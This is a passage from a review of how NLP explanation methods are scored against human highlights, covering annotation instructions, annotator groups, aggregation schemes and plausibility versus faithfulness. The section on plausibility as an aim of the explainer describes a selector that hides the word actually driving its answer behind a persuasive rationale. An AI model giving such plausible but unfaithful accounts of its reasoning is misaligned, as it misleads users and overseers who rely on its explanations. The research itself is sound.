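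By contrast, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, wanted highlights to contain only necessary words. Their annotators marked the words a reader would need to fill in a missing word. Senior annotators then judged whether the marked words were enough to predict the answer and whether any were redundant. They sent poor highlights back for correction and discarded those that still failed after three rounds.

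This procedure controls length, but if a review gives several sufficient reasons for its label, which one ends up in the reference is still arbitrary. An exhaustive reference would include them all.

### Words, phrases or sentences

The unit that annotators mark also affects which systems score well. DeYoung and colleagues tested one system that could select any words and another that could select only whole sentences. On film reviews, where people had marked phrases, the word-selecting system had a token F1 score of 0.285 and the sentence-selecting system 0.145. On FEVER, where people had marked whole sentences as evidence for or against a claim, the scores were 0.234 and 0.812. The unit probably explains only part of this reversal, because the word-selecting system used an older and weaker text representation on FEVER.

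Sentences are a sensible unit when the evidence is a complete statement, as it often is in fact-checking. But if a claim depends on "not" or on a date, sentence-level annotations can't be used to check whether a model picked out the crucial word. Word-level highlights allow that check, but a model scored against them loses points for including context that a reader would need. One fair way to score a model on a sentence-level dataset is to convert its highlights to sentences first, and to draw no conclusions about individual words.

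### Supporting words or words whose removal matters

*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) compared seven ways of asking annotators to mark important words. The texts were 100 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 100 commonsense questions from CoS-E, and three workers annotated each text under each set of instructions. The workers saw the correct label in advance and only had to highlight words that explained it.

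On SST-2, workers marked 36% of the words when asked for words that supported the label, but only 21% when asked for words whose removal would make them less confident in it. On CoS-E, the figures were 32% and 20%. Showing workers examples with long phrases raised the share to 45% on SST-2 and 38% on CoS-E. Other changes had no consistent effect. For example, replacing "support" with "critical for predicting" lowered the share on SST-2 and raised it on CoS-E. Asking for "parts" instead of "words" didn't reliably produce longer highlights, perhaps because the tool made workers enter a 0 or a 1 for every word.

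Asking annotators what would change if a word were removed is different from asking them which words support the label. In "a dull, tedious film", both adjectives support a negative label, but removing either one leaves the other, so a reader's confidence may barely change. Someone who followed the removal instruction literally might mark neither, so a reference based on removal leaves out evidence that appears twice. The instruction is good at finding negations, because removing "not" from "not worth seeing" reverses the meaning.

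The instructions also changed which explanation method looked best. Chiang and Lee compared five methods with the SST-2 highlights, using kappa with the closest of the three annotators. Integrated Gradients came first under two sets of instructions and third under the other five. It scored 0.47 with the removal instruction, against 0.42 for each of the two other gradient-based methods, but 0.34 with the long-phrase examples, against 0.41 for each of the other two. Occlusion scored no higher with the removal instruction than when workers marked "parts" that supported the label (0.34 in both cases), even though it works by deleting each word in turn and measuring the effect on the model.

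These differences are small and come from 100 sentences, and Chiang and Lee report no significance test. They also let the methods mark more words when the human highlights were longer, so the instructions affected the methods' highlights as well as the human ones. Still, published comparisons of explanation methods often rely on differences this small.

### How e-SNLI's rules shape its highlights

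Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, gave annotators a pair of sentences together with the correct label. The first sentence is the premise, the second is the hypothesis, and the label is entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Annotators highlighted the essential words, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. The rules about where they could highlight depended on the label. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), sets them out in full:

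| Label | Words in the premise | Words in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one | Optional |
| Contradiction | At least one | At least one |
| Neutral | None allowed | At least one |

Camburu and colleagues intended their highlighting rules to stop workers from confusing the two sentences and to filter out bad explanations, but the rules also let someone infer labels without reading either sentence. A pair with no highlights in the premise must be neutral, and any other pair must be entailment or contradiction. If the three labels are equally common, a person who sees only which sentences contain highlights could label every neutral pair correctly and guess right on half of the others. That gives an accuracy of at least 67%, compared with 33% from guessing alone. A system that learns to imitate these highlights could pass the label on to a classifier in the same way.

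The rules can also exclude words that annotators considered important. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a child in a swing, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The annotator explained that "child" doesn't imply "daughter" and "woman" doesn't imply "mother". All four words matter to this argument, but the annotator could highlight only "daughter" and "mother". If those two words are the reference, a model that highlights all four has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, while a model that highlights only those two gets a perfect score even if it ignores the premise.

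Camburu and colleagues also asked annotators to focus on the less obvious elements rather than words repeated in both sentences. If the premise is that a man leans over a pickup truck and the hypothesis is that he is touching a truck, annotators should focus on "leans over" and "touching". The repeated words "man" and "truck" are part of why the hypothesis follows, but pointing them out is uninformative. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) quotes this instruction and then treats the highlighted words as those a plausible model should emphasise. The instruction was meant to help people write informative explanations, and it isn't clear that a model should meet the same standard.

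In e-SNLI, the amount of evidence required depends on the label. For entailment, annotators had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise, but for neutral and contradiction pairs they only had to mention one relevant element. DeYoung and colleagues nevertheless list e-SNLI among the datasets whose highlights are more or less exhaustive by default. The stricter requirement for entailment was hard to enforce. When Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations, the error rate was about 20% for entailment, against 7% for neutral pairs and 9% for contradictions, partly because annotators often gave only one of the arguments they needed.

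### Labels with nothing to highlight

An annotator who decides that a comment contains no personal attack may have nothing to mark. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, uses this example to show that some labels depend on a lack of evidence. Neutral sentence pairs are similar. In a pair from Jiang and colleagues, the premise says that a museum displays some wax models and the hypothesis says that thousands of people come to see them. One annotator chose neutral because the premise doesn't mention the number of visitors, and no word in the premise expresses that reason. The report of a clinical trial that found no effect is different because it usually contains a sentence saying so.

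Many tools don't accept an empty highlight. Sullivan and colleagues required at least one highlighted word per review, and Chiang and Lee rejected submissions with none. This rule can catch careless workers. On CoS-E, workers with approval ratings above 80% left about 17% of highlights empty despite a clear warning, compared with 1.7% for workers with ratings above 95%. But on a harmless comment, the rule would force careful annotators to invent evidence. Another option is to drop the difficult label, as DeYoung and colleagues did with FEVER claims that lacked enough information, but then the benchmark can't test explanations for that label.

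Overlap scores don't handle empty references well either. If the human marks nothing and the model marks a single word, token F1 is 0. If neither marks anything, they agree completely, but the formula divides zero by zero. Methods that always highlight the top k tokens can never match an empty reference. It would be better to give annotators a "no evidence in the text" button, to distinguish deliberate blanks from skipped items, and to report separately how often the model also leaves such texts blank. Empty rationales also cause problems in tests that run a model on the rationale alone.

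Sometimes the evidence for an answer isn't in the text. When Jakobsen and colleagues simply asked for "evidence" of a review's sentiment, annotators often marked positive or negative words. The researchers expected the same request to confuse people on commonsense questions, where much of the reason for an answer is the reader's own knowledge, so they explained that other workers had written the questions to be easy to answer with common sense. Even within this one study, the instructions for highlighting differed somewhat between the two tasks.

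### Reasons or justifications

Annotators who are given a label can at most report what would justify it, since they didn't choose it themselves. e-SNLI and Chiang and Lee's experiments used this procedure. All the highlights then support the same label, which makes them easier to combine. In *ER-Test* (2022), the overlap between annotators' highlights was 0.78 when they only had to highlight and 0.66 when they also had to choose a label. Some of that difference may be because annotators who chose different labels needed different evidence.

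People who choose their own label are more likely to believe what they are justifying, but they may still work out the justification afterwards. Sullivan and colleagues' participants chose a label on one screen and highlighted words on the next. Brandl and Eberle's annotators read a claim and five pieces of evidence, marked words, and only then chose a label. This order keeps people from fitting their highlights to a label they have already submitted, but they may well have decided on a label while reading.

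Asking annotators for a rationale can also change their decisions. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* examined more than 10,000 judgements of whether web pages were relevant to a search, and found that people judged more reliably when they had to supply a rationale. They may have read more carefully because they expected to justify themselves. If so, their highlights might accurately record how they decided in the study but be a poor guide to how people normally judge web pages.

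Tan draws on psychology to argue that people often can't report their reasons even when they try. Nisbett and Wilson found in 1977 that people's accounts of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. In a later study of admissions decisions, people cited legitimate information to defend preferences that were based on race. Highlights can have the same problem. An annotator might label a review negative because of its clumsy spelling, then highlight "boring". Tan also points out that highlights don't show how the evidence leads to the label, so even a sincere annotator's highlights leave out much of the reasoning.

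Most annotation tasks also ask only for evidence that supports the chosen label. Sullivan and colleagues had some participants highlight words that supported the label they had rejected, and the median participant marked between 3.5% and 4.8% of the text. In two of the three versions with this extra step, more than 70% of participants marked at least one word as evidence for both labels. In "not very interesting", for example, people marked the whole phrase as negative and "interesting" as positive. If an annotator weighed good points against bad ones, ordinary highlights would show only the points that supported the final label.

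If the highlights are meant to show which words are good evidence for a label, a justification the annotator came up with after choosing the label can be adequate, and it may be better than the annotator's real reason. Researchers who want to know how people reach decisions need some evidence besides the highlights.

### Highlights and eye movements

Eye tracking is one possible source of such evidence, because it records what people look at while they work out an answer. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, used recordings of people (126 for English, 51 for Spanish and 19 for German) who read a question and then looked for the answer in a paragraph. Software estimated from their webcams how long they looked at each word, and the researchers compared these times with the answers that other people had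 marked.

The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word received more looking time than a randomly chosen unmarked one. The averages were around 0.6 for English and Spanish and 0.7 for German, where 0.5 is chance, so people looked only a little longer at the answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces a prediction back through a network, scored between 0.67 and 0.96 on models trained to find these answers. People have to read much of the paragraph to find the answer, and their looking times include that search, so the higher scores are little evidence that the models read in a more human way.

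Poor recordings probably account for some of the gap. On a subset of the English texts, a group of volunteers with more accurate tracking had median scores between 0.77 and 0.81. In a small controlled test, tracking accuracy averaged 54% for people without glasses and 20% for people with them. Even with better cameras, looking time would probably reflect difficulty as well as importance, because people who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer incorrectly.

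Gaze and highlights tended to favour the same explanation methods. Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods for each of four models in three languages, once by how closely they matched the marked answers and once by how closely they matched looking times. The two rankings had a significant positive correlation in 9 of the 12 cases, ranging from 0.52 to 0.97. Attention weights from a model's first layer tended to rank higher against gaze than against the marked answers.

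However, participants in this study marked answers to questions, not reasons for a label, so the results are weak evidence of whether someone who highlights "boring" in a film review was persuaded by that word. A more direct test would track people's eye movements while they decide on a review's label, before they know they will have to highlight anything, and then compare where they looked with the words they highlight.

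## Differences between groups of annotators, and ways of combining their highlights

People given the same tool and instructions still highlight different words, so a model's score depends on whose highlights make up the reference. If people of different ages or ethnicities recognise different evidence, highlights collected mostly from one group would favour models that match that group. Jakobsen and colleagues looked for such differences among 744 Black, Latino and White annotators, dividing each ethnic group into people under 36 and people over 37.

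Each person labelled about 10 texts and highlighted the words that supported each label. The texts were film reviews from SST-2, reviews of products and services from a dataset called DynaSent, and commonsense questions from CoS-E. Six people, one from each group, annotated each text. The researchers expected people who chose different labels to highlight different words, so they compared highlights only for the 522 of 1,243 texts on which all six chose the same label. This keeps differences in labels from affecting the comparison, but it probably also removes many of the texts that people from different backgrounds read differently.

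### How closely the groups matched each other and the models

The average token F1 between two groups was 0.63 on DynaSent, 0.57 on SST-2 and 0.46 on CoS-E. Agreement varied much less by group than by dataset. Across all three datasets, young Black annotators agreed least with the other groups, at 0.54, and the two White groups agreed most, at 0.58.

Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 language models on the same tasks and extracted model rationales with two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across a model's layers. With LRP, the average token F1 between models and annotators was 0.29, about the same as for random marking. Two people from different groups therefore matched each other about twice as closely as the average model matched either of them.

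The average gap between a model's best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054. On the two review datasets, models matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, with one exception: on SST-2, they matched young White annotators better than older ones. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the film reviews come from a website popular with younger people. But the length of the highlights would predict both the pattern and the exception:

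| Dataset | Ethnic group | Share of text marked by older annotators | Share marked by younger annotators | Better matched by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | Black | 33.7% | 32.5% | Older |
| DynaSent | Latino | 31.5% | 29.8% | Older |
| DynaSent | White | 34.7% | 29.1% | Older |
| SST-2 | Black | 32.1% | 25.1% | Older |
| SST-2 | Latino | 30.7% | 27.8% | Older |
| SST-2 | White | 29.1% | 32.7% | Younger |

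In all six comparisons, the models agreed more with whichever age group highlighted more text. Chance alone could produce this pattern, since chance agreement in this study rises with the length of a group's highlights. On CoS-E, where the six groups each highlighted between 31.9% and 34.1% of the text, the models' agreement showed no large differences between groups. Recomputing the scores with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would show how much of the age difference remains.

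Larger models predicted labels better but mostly matched people's highlights less well. With attention rollout, the correlation between model size and token F1 was between −0.3 and −0.4 on each dataset. With LRP it was −0.3 on DynaSent, 0 on SST-2 and +0.5 on CoS-E, so its sign on CoS-E depends on the attribution method. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest, because Jakobsen and colleagues counted each model six times, once per group. With 16 independent models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant. They found no relation between a model's size and the gap between its best- and worst-matched groups.

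### Group differences or individual differences

Only one person from each group annotated each text, so a difference between two groups on a text may just be a difference between two individuals. We can't tell from these data, for example, whether two young Latino annotators would agree with each other more than with annotators from other groups.

The published figures allow a partial check of whether age or ethnicity shaped what people highlight. If either did, groups that share one of them should agree more than groups that share neither. Averaged over the three datasets, token F1 was 0.56 for pairs of groups with the same ethnicity, 0.56 for pairs of the same age and 0.55 for pairs that differed in both. In these data, then, sharing an age bracket or ethnicity was almost unrelated to whether two people highlighted the same words. The check could miss a habit found only in one group, such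 as young Black annotators.

Individual variation alone could also produce a gap between groups as large as the one observed. Each group had 26 annotators on SST-2. Suppose group membership makes no difference, but people vary in how closely their highlights match a given model, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected gap between the highest and lowest averages of six random groups of that size would then be about 0.05.

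The groups also differed in more than age and ethnicity. On SST-2, 69% of the young White annotators were women, compared with 31% of the young Latino ones. The researchers excluded people whose stated ethnicity didn't match the one they were recruited under, and smaller numbers who gave a different age or failed an attention check. These exclusions removed 141 of 389 Latino participants, many of whom also identified as White, but 44 of the 540 others. The remaining Latino annotators may not be typical of Latino people.

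A better test would have several people from each group annotate the same texts, then compare agreement within groups with agreement between them. Researchers have compared labels this way, with mixed results. In a preliminary analysis in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), overall agreement was low (a kappa of 0.25), but members of many demographic groups agreed well with each other and differed significantly from the majority. However, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) found that adding demographic attributes to a model of individual annotators didn't significantly improve its predictions of what they would label as toxic. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average behaviour explains that of its members.

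The task may explain some of this conflict. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that group identity affects judgements of hate speech and toxicity, but doesn't consistently explain differences on sentiment or natural language inference. Two of Jakobsen and colleagues' three datasets were about sentiment, so they may have looked where group differences are small. A similar study of hate speech could well find larger differences.

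Recruiting annotators from only one group would be risky even if demographic effects were weak. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that people from a range of backgrounds should be heard even if they agree on most items, and that they may still disagree on specific topics.

Fairness research on explanations often overlooks who the annotators were. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) measure whether model rationales are equally plausible for posts about different groups, including women, Muslims and refugees. They use the largest gap in average plausibility between any two groups of posts, but score every post against a single combined reference. A small gap would not show that Muslim readers find the explanations of anti-Muslim posts convincing, because the reference doesn't record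 whether any of the annotators were Muslim.

### Four ways to score against several people

Suppose annotator A marks tokens 1, 2 and 3 of a text, B marks 3 and 4, and C marks 3, 4 and 7. Researchers can use their highlights in at least four ways:

- A majority reference keeps the tokens that more than half of the annotators marked, which are 3 and 4.
- A union reference keeps every token that anyone marked, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7.
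- A soft rationale gives each token the share of annotators who marked it. Token 3 gets 1, token 4 gets 2/3, and tokens 1, 2 and 7 get 1/3 each.
- Individual scoring compares the model with each person separately and averages the results.

A model that marks tokens 1, 2 and 3 has a token F1 of 0.40 against the majority and 0.75 against the union. Its scores against A, B and C are 1, 0.40 and 0.33, which average 0.58. One way to score it against the soft rationale is to count each token by its weight. The model's three tokens then have a combined weight of 5/3, out of 8/3 for the whole text, and F1 is 2 × 5/3 / (3 + 8/3) = 0.59.

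The table adds two other models, one that marks exactly the majority tokens and one that marks the whole union:

| Tokens the model marks | Majority | Union | Soft | Average over individuals | Worst-matched individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The model that marks tokens 3 and 4 ranks first when scored against the majority highlights and last when scored against the union. It also ranks first when scores against individual annotators are averaged, but a researcher who wants to avoid a model that matches any annotator poorly would choose the one that marks every token in the union.

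The majority rule is ambiguous when the number of annotators is even. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) includes a token if at least 50% of the available annotators marked it. HateXplain has highlights from two or three people per post, according to Mathew and colleagues. A token therefore needs two votes when there are three annotators but only one when there are two, which makes the "majority" the union of their highlights. Requiring more than 50% would give the intersection for two annotators.

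A union reference grows with the number of annotators. If 10% of people would mark a certain word, that word has a 27% chance of being in the union of three annotators and a 65% chance of being in the union of ten. Scores against unions are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of annotators. One careless annotator can also add half a sentence to the union.

Soft rationales show how much annotators agreed on each token, but not which tokens the same annotator marked. In the example, a model that marks tokens 1 and 2 gets the same soft score as one that marks 2 and 7, although A marked both 1 and 2 and nobody marked both 2 and 7. Averaging the scores against individual annotators doesn't separate the models either, since both average 0.27. They differ only in the score against the closest annotator, which is 0.80 for the first model and 0.40 for the second.

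The weights can also depend on a setting that the researchers choose. When Mathew and colleagues trained models on soft rationales, they used the softmax function to convert the shares into weights that add up to 1. Without adjustment, a word that everyone marked would get only 2.7 times the weight of a word that nobody marked, so they added a parameter to sharpen the contrast and tuned it on held-out data.

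Scoring a model against each annotator separately keeps all the information about how they differ, provided researchers report more than the average. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) trained models to imitate the written explanations, rather than highlights, that each of four annotators gave for their labels. On a 0–100 measure of shared word sequences, one of their models averaged 24, but its scores for the four people ranged from 18 to 34. The best-matched annotator was the only German, the only postdoctoral researcher and the oldest of the four, so we can't tell from these scores whether any of those characteristics mattered.

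### How the reference affects rankings on hate speech

Muscato and colleagues compared several of these options on HateXplain's English posts and HateBRXplain's Brazilian Instagram comments. They retrained two existing systems that learn from human highlights. Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) first learns to fill in hidden parts of the highlights, then learns the labels. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) learns the labels while matching its attention weights to the highlights.

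The researchers varied the highlights that the systems learned from, using majority, union and soft versions, as well as randomly chosen tokens and every token in the text. They took attention weights as the model rationales and measured plausibility with IoU F1, token F1 and AUPRC. Their AUPRC uses the soft rationale, so it takes account of how many people marked each token. They also measured faithfulness and how concentrated the rationales were. These are some of the plausibility results:

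| Language | System | Highlights used in training | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | MRP | Majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| English | MRP | Union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| English | SRA | Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| English | SRA | Random tokens | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| English | SRA | Soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Portuguese | SRA | Majority | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
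| Portuguese | SRA | Union | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Portuguese | SRA | Soft | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

In English, the version of MRP trained on majority highlights came ninth of ten on IoU F1 but fourth on AUPRC. The version trained on unions came fifth on IoU F1 and last on AUPRC. Across the ten English systems, the correlation between the two measures was 0.01. However, the two measures use different references as well as different scoring formulas, so we can't tell from these results which difference reorders the systems. Scoring the same model rationales with the same formula against each reference would isolate the effect of the reference.

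Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions of the highlights generally give better results. The English plausibility scores partly support this. SRA trained on soft rationales had the highest token F1 and AUPRC, but the system trained on random tokens had the highest IoU F1, which suggests that small differences on that measure mean little. In Portuguese, SRA trained on majority highlights scored highest on all three measures. The Portuguese annotators' average IoU was 0.67, nearly twice the English figure, so soft rationales had less disagreement to preserve.

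Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few hundredths are unreliable. The significance tests compare scores on yes-or-no measures with scores on graded ones, such as IoU F1 with AUPRC, so a significant difference would not show that training on soft rationales works better than training on majority highlights.

The English post about refugees and liberals, which two annotators called hate speech and a third called offensive, shows how the two kinds of training can lead to different results. The SRA system trained on majority highlights marked six words, exactly those that at least two people had marked. The system trained on soft rationales marked nine, exactly those that at least one person had marked. Each system scores 1 against the reference it matches and 0.80 against the other, so which one is more plausible depends on the choice of reference. The first system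 also predicted hate speech, like the majority, while the second predicted offensive, like the third annotator.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

The argument for using the majority's highlights as the reference assumes that a word either is evidence or isn't, and that people sometimes get it wrong. Xu and Jurgens trace this approach to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates how often each annotator departs from them, gives more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats until the estimates settle. A simple majority vote also helps if mistakes are independent. If each annotator judges a word correctly 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time with three annotators and 94% with five.

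Majority voting tends to discard a minority's highlights even when the minority has good reasons for them. Suppose a third of readers would highlight a phrase because they recognise it as a coded insult. There is a 26% chance that a majority of three annotators would highlight it, but only a 14% chance with nine annotators. Recruiting more people makes the reference more stable, but also more likely to leave out the insult.

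Voting on each token separately causes another problem when a text contains several good reasons for its label. If one annotator marks "dull", another marks "overlong" and a third marks "badly acted", no word has a majority, so the reference is empty. A union would keep all three, but Dawid and Skene's method would probably treat them as errors, even though any of them would justify a negative label.

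Some evidence suggests that disputed words, which only some annotators marked, are useful to models. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, compared the union of HateXplain highlights (the words that at least one annotator marked) with their intersection (the words that every annotator marked). All four models came closer to their original confidence in the correct label when they saw only the union than when they saw only the intersection. Training with the union also mostly gave better results. But the union contains more words, and any additional words might help. Adding the same number of unmarked words to the intersection would show whether the disputed words help more than other words do.

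The earlier paper *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) had partly opposite results. Training a model to attend only to words that all annotators had marked improved its accuracy. Training on all words marked by at least one annotator didn't, but it did lead to high plausibility scores. Whether disputed words help may therefore depend on the model and on what the researchers want to improve.

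Researchers could choose between the two views more easily if they asked the same people to highlight the same texts again some weeks later. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so some differences between two people are probably no larger than one person's differences from day to day. Averaging out such differences loses nothing of value. But if annotator A marks tokens 1, 2 and 3 both times and annotator B marks 3 and 4 both times, their disagreement is stable, and a single reference would misrepresent at least one of them.

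## Why matching human highlights does not show what a model relied on

Even if all annotators marked the same words, a model rationale that matched them could still misrepresent what the model relied on. Overlap scores such as token F1 and kappa compare only the words people marked with the words an explanation method marked, so the model can affect the score only through the method's marks. If a method marks the same words for two models, both explanations get the same score, even if the models reached their answers in different ways.

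Suppose a film review includes the phrases "dull from start" and "I fell asleep", and an annotator marks only "dull from start". Two classifiers, A and B, label the review negative with 95% confidence. Deleting "dull from start" cuts A's confidence to 40% but leaves B's at 94%, and deleting "I fell asleep" does the reverse. An explanation method that marks "dull from start" for both classifiers gets a token F1 of 1 each time, even though it is wrong about B. If it correctly marked "I fell asleep" for B, it would score 0. Researchers could detect the error by deleting words, but not by comparing the method's highlights with the annotator's.

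### A highlighter that never consults the model

In the extreme case, an explanation can closely match human highlights without using any information from the model. A developer could train a separate network on thousands of human highlights to mark the words people would mark, then attach it to a classifier and present its marks as the classifier's reasons. The network would never receive the classifier's weights, internal activations or answers. Its overlap score would probably still be high, as it was for the system that DeYoung and colleagues trained on e-SNLI's human highlights.

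If an explanation method ignores the classifier, its score for matching human highlights would stay the same even if the classifier's weights were replaced with random ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites work by Adebayo and colleagues showing that a method whose output doesn't change after this replacement explains nothing about the model. Similarly, in images, an edge detector traces the outlines of objects, which can look like a sensible explanation of how a model recognised them. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the detector is unrelated to the model, and that overlap measures can't detect this because they compare explanations with prior knowledge that is also independent of the model.

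If the classifier labels a negative review positive, the imagined network still marks the evidence that the review is negative. Annotators marked that evidence too, so the explanation scores highly even though it supports an answer the classifier didn't give.

### Why people can't judge faithfulness by looking

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use human judgements of an explanation's quality. If people could tell whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct explanations for training or scoring a method.

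They also argue against using human gold labels, the answers people consider correct. A method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, but a test based on correct answers favours explanations of what the model should have done. Human highlights usually justify the correct label, so scoring faithfulness against them would break both rules.

These rules still allow researchers to use what they know about how a model was built. If they program a classifier to look only at the first word of each text, they know that a faithful explanation must mark that word.

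Jacovi and Goldberg show why the distinction matters with the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because an odd explanation would at least give the judge a reason to doubt the prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

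An explanation can even help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations more, so they do better at their task, although the highlights don't show what the model relied on. If the model were right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a user who reversed its answer whenever punctuation was highlighted would be right every time. A real system wouldn't have the correct answers to check against, but it could provide some of the same benefit by highlighting content words only when the model was confident.

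### Plausibility as an aim of the explainer

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is an aim of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. People explain decisions for several reasons, such as to teach, to assign blame or to persuade others that the decision was right. Plausibility mainly helps with persuasion, but someone who asks why a model made a decision usually wants to understand it. Developers who reward a model for plausible explanations therefore reward it for persuading users, even when its answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the result to a lie rather than an innocent mistake, and consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

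One example is a system with two parts, a selector that picks out words and a predictor that receives only those words. The selector has learned to imitate human highlights. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". In the training data, "Iran" was strongly associated with negative reviews, so the selector in effect classifies this review as negative. But people avoid citing "Iran" as a reason, so the selector instead sends "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the answer positive. The highlight is faithful in the narrow sense that the predictor received nothing else, but it omits the word that determined the answer.

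This case is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg found signs that existing two-part systems can make such hidden decisions. They gave a new classifier only the positions of the selected words in film reviews. For one system, the classifier predicted the verdict correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions therefore carried information about the verdict, although this doesn't prove that the predictor used it.

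The argument about aims is weaker for an attribution method such as Integrated Gradients, which calculates scores from the model without using human highlights. But if researchers try 20 methods or settings and keep the one that best matches those highlights, they still select for plausibility, much as training would.

### When a match is evidence of faithfulness

Accurate models probably use much of the evidence that people use. If so, a method that correctly identifies a model's evidence should often match human highlights, and a match should count in its favour. How much it counts depends on how likely an unfaithful method would be to match as well:

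P(faithful | match) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here *p* is the probability, before seeing the match, that the method is faithful. The probability of a match is *a* if the method is faithful and *b* if it isn't. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.8. If *b* is 0.2, a match raises the probability of faithfulness to 0.8. If *b* is also 0.8, it stays at 0.5. If *b* is 0.95, as it might be for a network that has learned to imitate human highlights, it falls to 0.46.

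A match between an explanation and human highlights is strong evidence that the explanation is faithful only if the model uses the text people highlighted and an unfaithful method would be unlikely to select it. Good accuracy makes the first condition more likely, but many texts contain several clues to the label, and an accurate model may use ones that people didn't highlight. The second condition fails if the method was trained on human highlights, or if almost any method would select the words people mark, as is often the case with adjectives in film reviews.

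The overlap between human highlights and a model's explanation depends on which evidence the model used and how accurately the explanation method reports it, and both are unknown. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites the view that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness.

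Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, provide evidence that accurate models do use the words people mark. They trained three language models on e-SNLI, on FEVER and on short biographies of medical workers, where the task is to identify the person's occupation. They hid words and counted how often the prediction changed. On e-SNLI, hiding the human highlights changed 50% to 51% of predictions, while hiding the same number of random words changed 27% to 28%. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, hiding the human highlights changed more predictions than hiding the words chosen by any explanation method they tested.

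As the models became more accurate, their rationales tended to match human highlights more closely. With Input×Gradient, an attribution method, the correlation between accuracy and overlap during training on FEVER was 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70 for the three models. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate highly. Token F1 on FEVER rose by only 1 to 7 percentage points, ending between 0.36 and 0.39, while random words scored 0.34. On the biographies, where the models were already accurate, the correlations were 0.58, −0.09 and 0.61.

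### Whether plausible methods tend to be faithful

The table compares explanation methods for Llama-3-8B, one of the models trained in the same experiments. Saliency is another gradient-based method, and a self-explanation consists of the words the model lists when prompted.

| Words chosen by | e-SNLI: token F1 with people | e-SNLI: predictions changed by hiding them | Biographies: token F1 with people | Biographies: predictions changed by hiding them |
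|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 0.30 | 22% | 0.60 | 16% |
| Attention weights | 0.29 | 30% | 0.30 | 11% |
| Saliency | 0.45 | 45% | 0.42 | 15% |
| Input×Gradient | 0.49 | 46% | 0.47 | 19% |
| Random choice | 0.27 | 28% | 0.22 | 1% |

On e-SNLI and FEVER, the method that best matched people was also the most faithful by this measure for all three models. On the biographies, this was not true for any model. For both Llama models, self-explanations matched people best, but hiding the words Input×Gradient chose changed more predictions, by a margin of only about three biographies.

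Fayyaz and colleagues weakened their comparison by measuring overlap using rationales for the correct label, but faithfulness using rationales for the label the model predicted. When the model was wrong, the two measures applied to different rationales.

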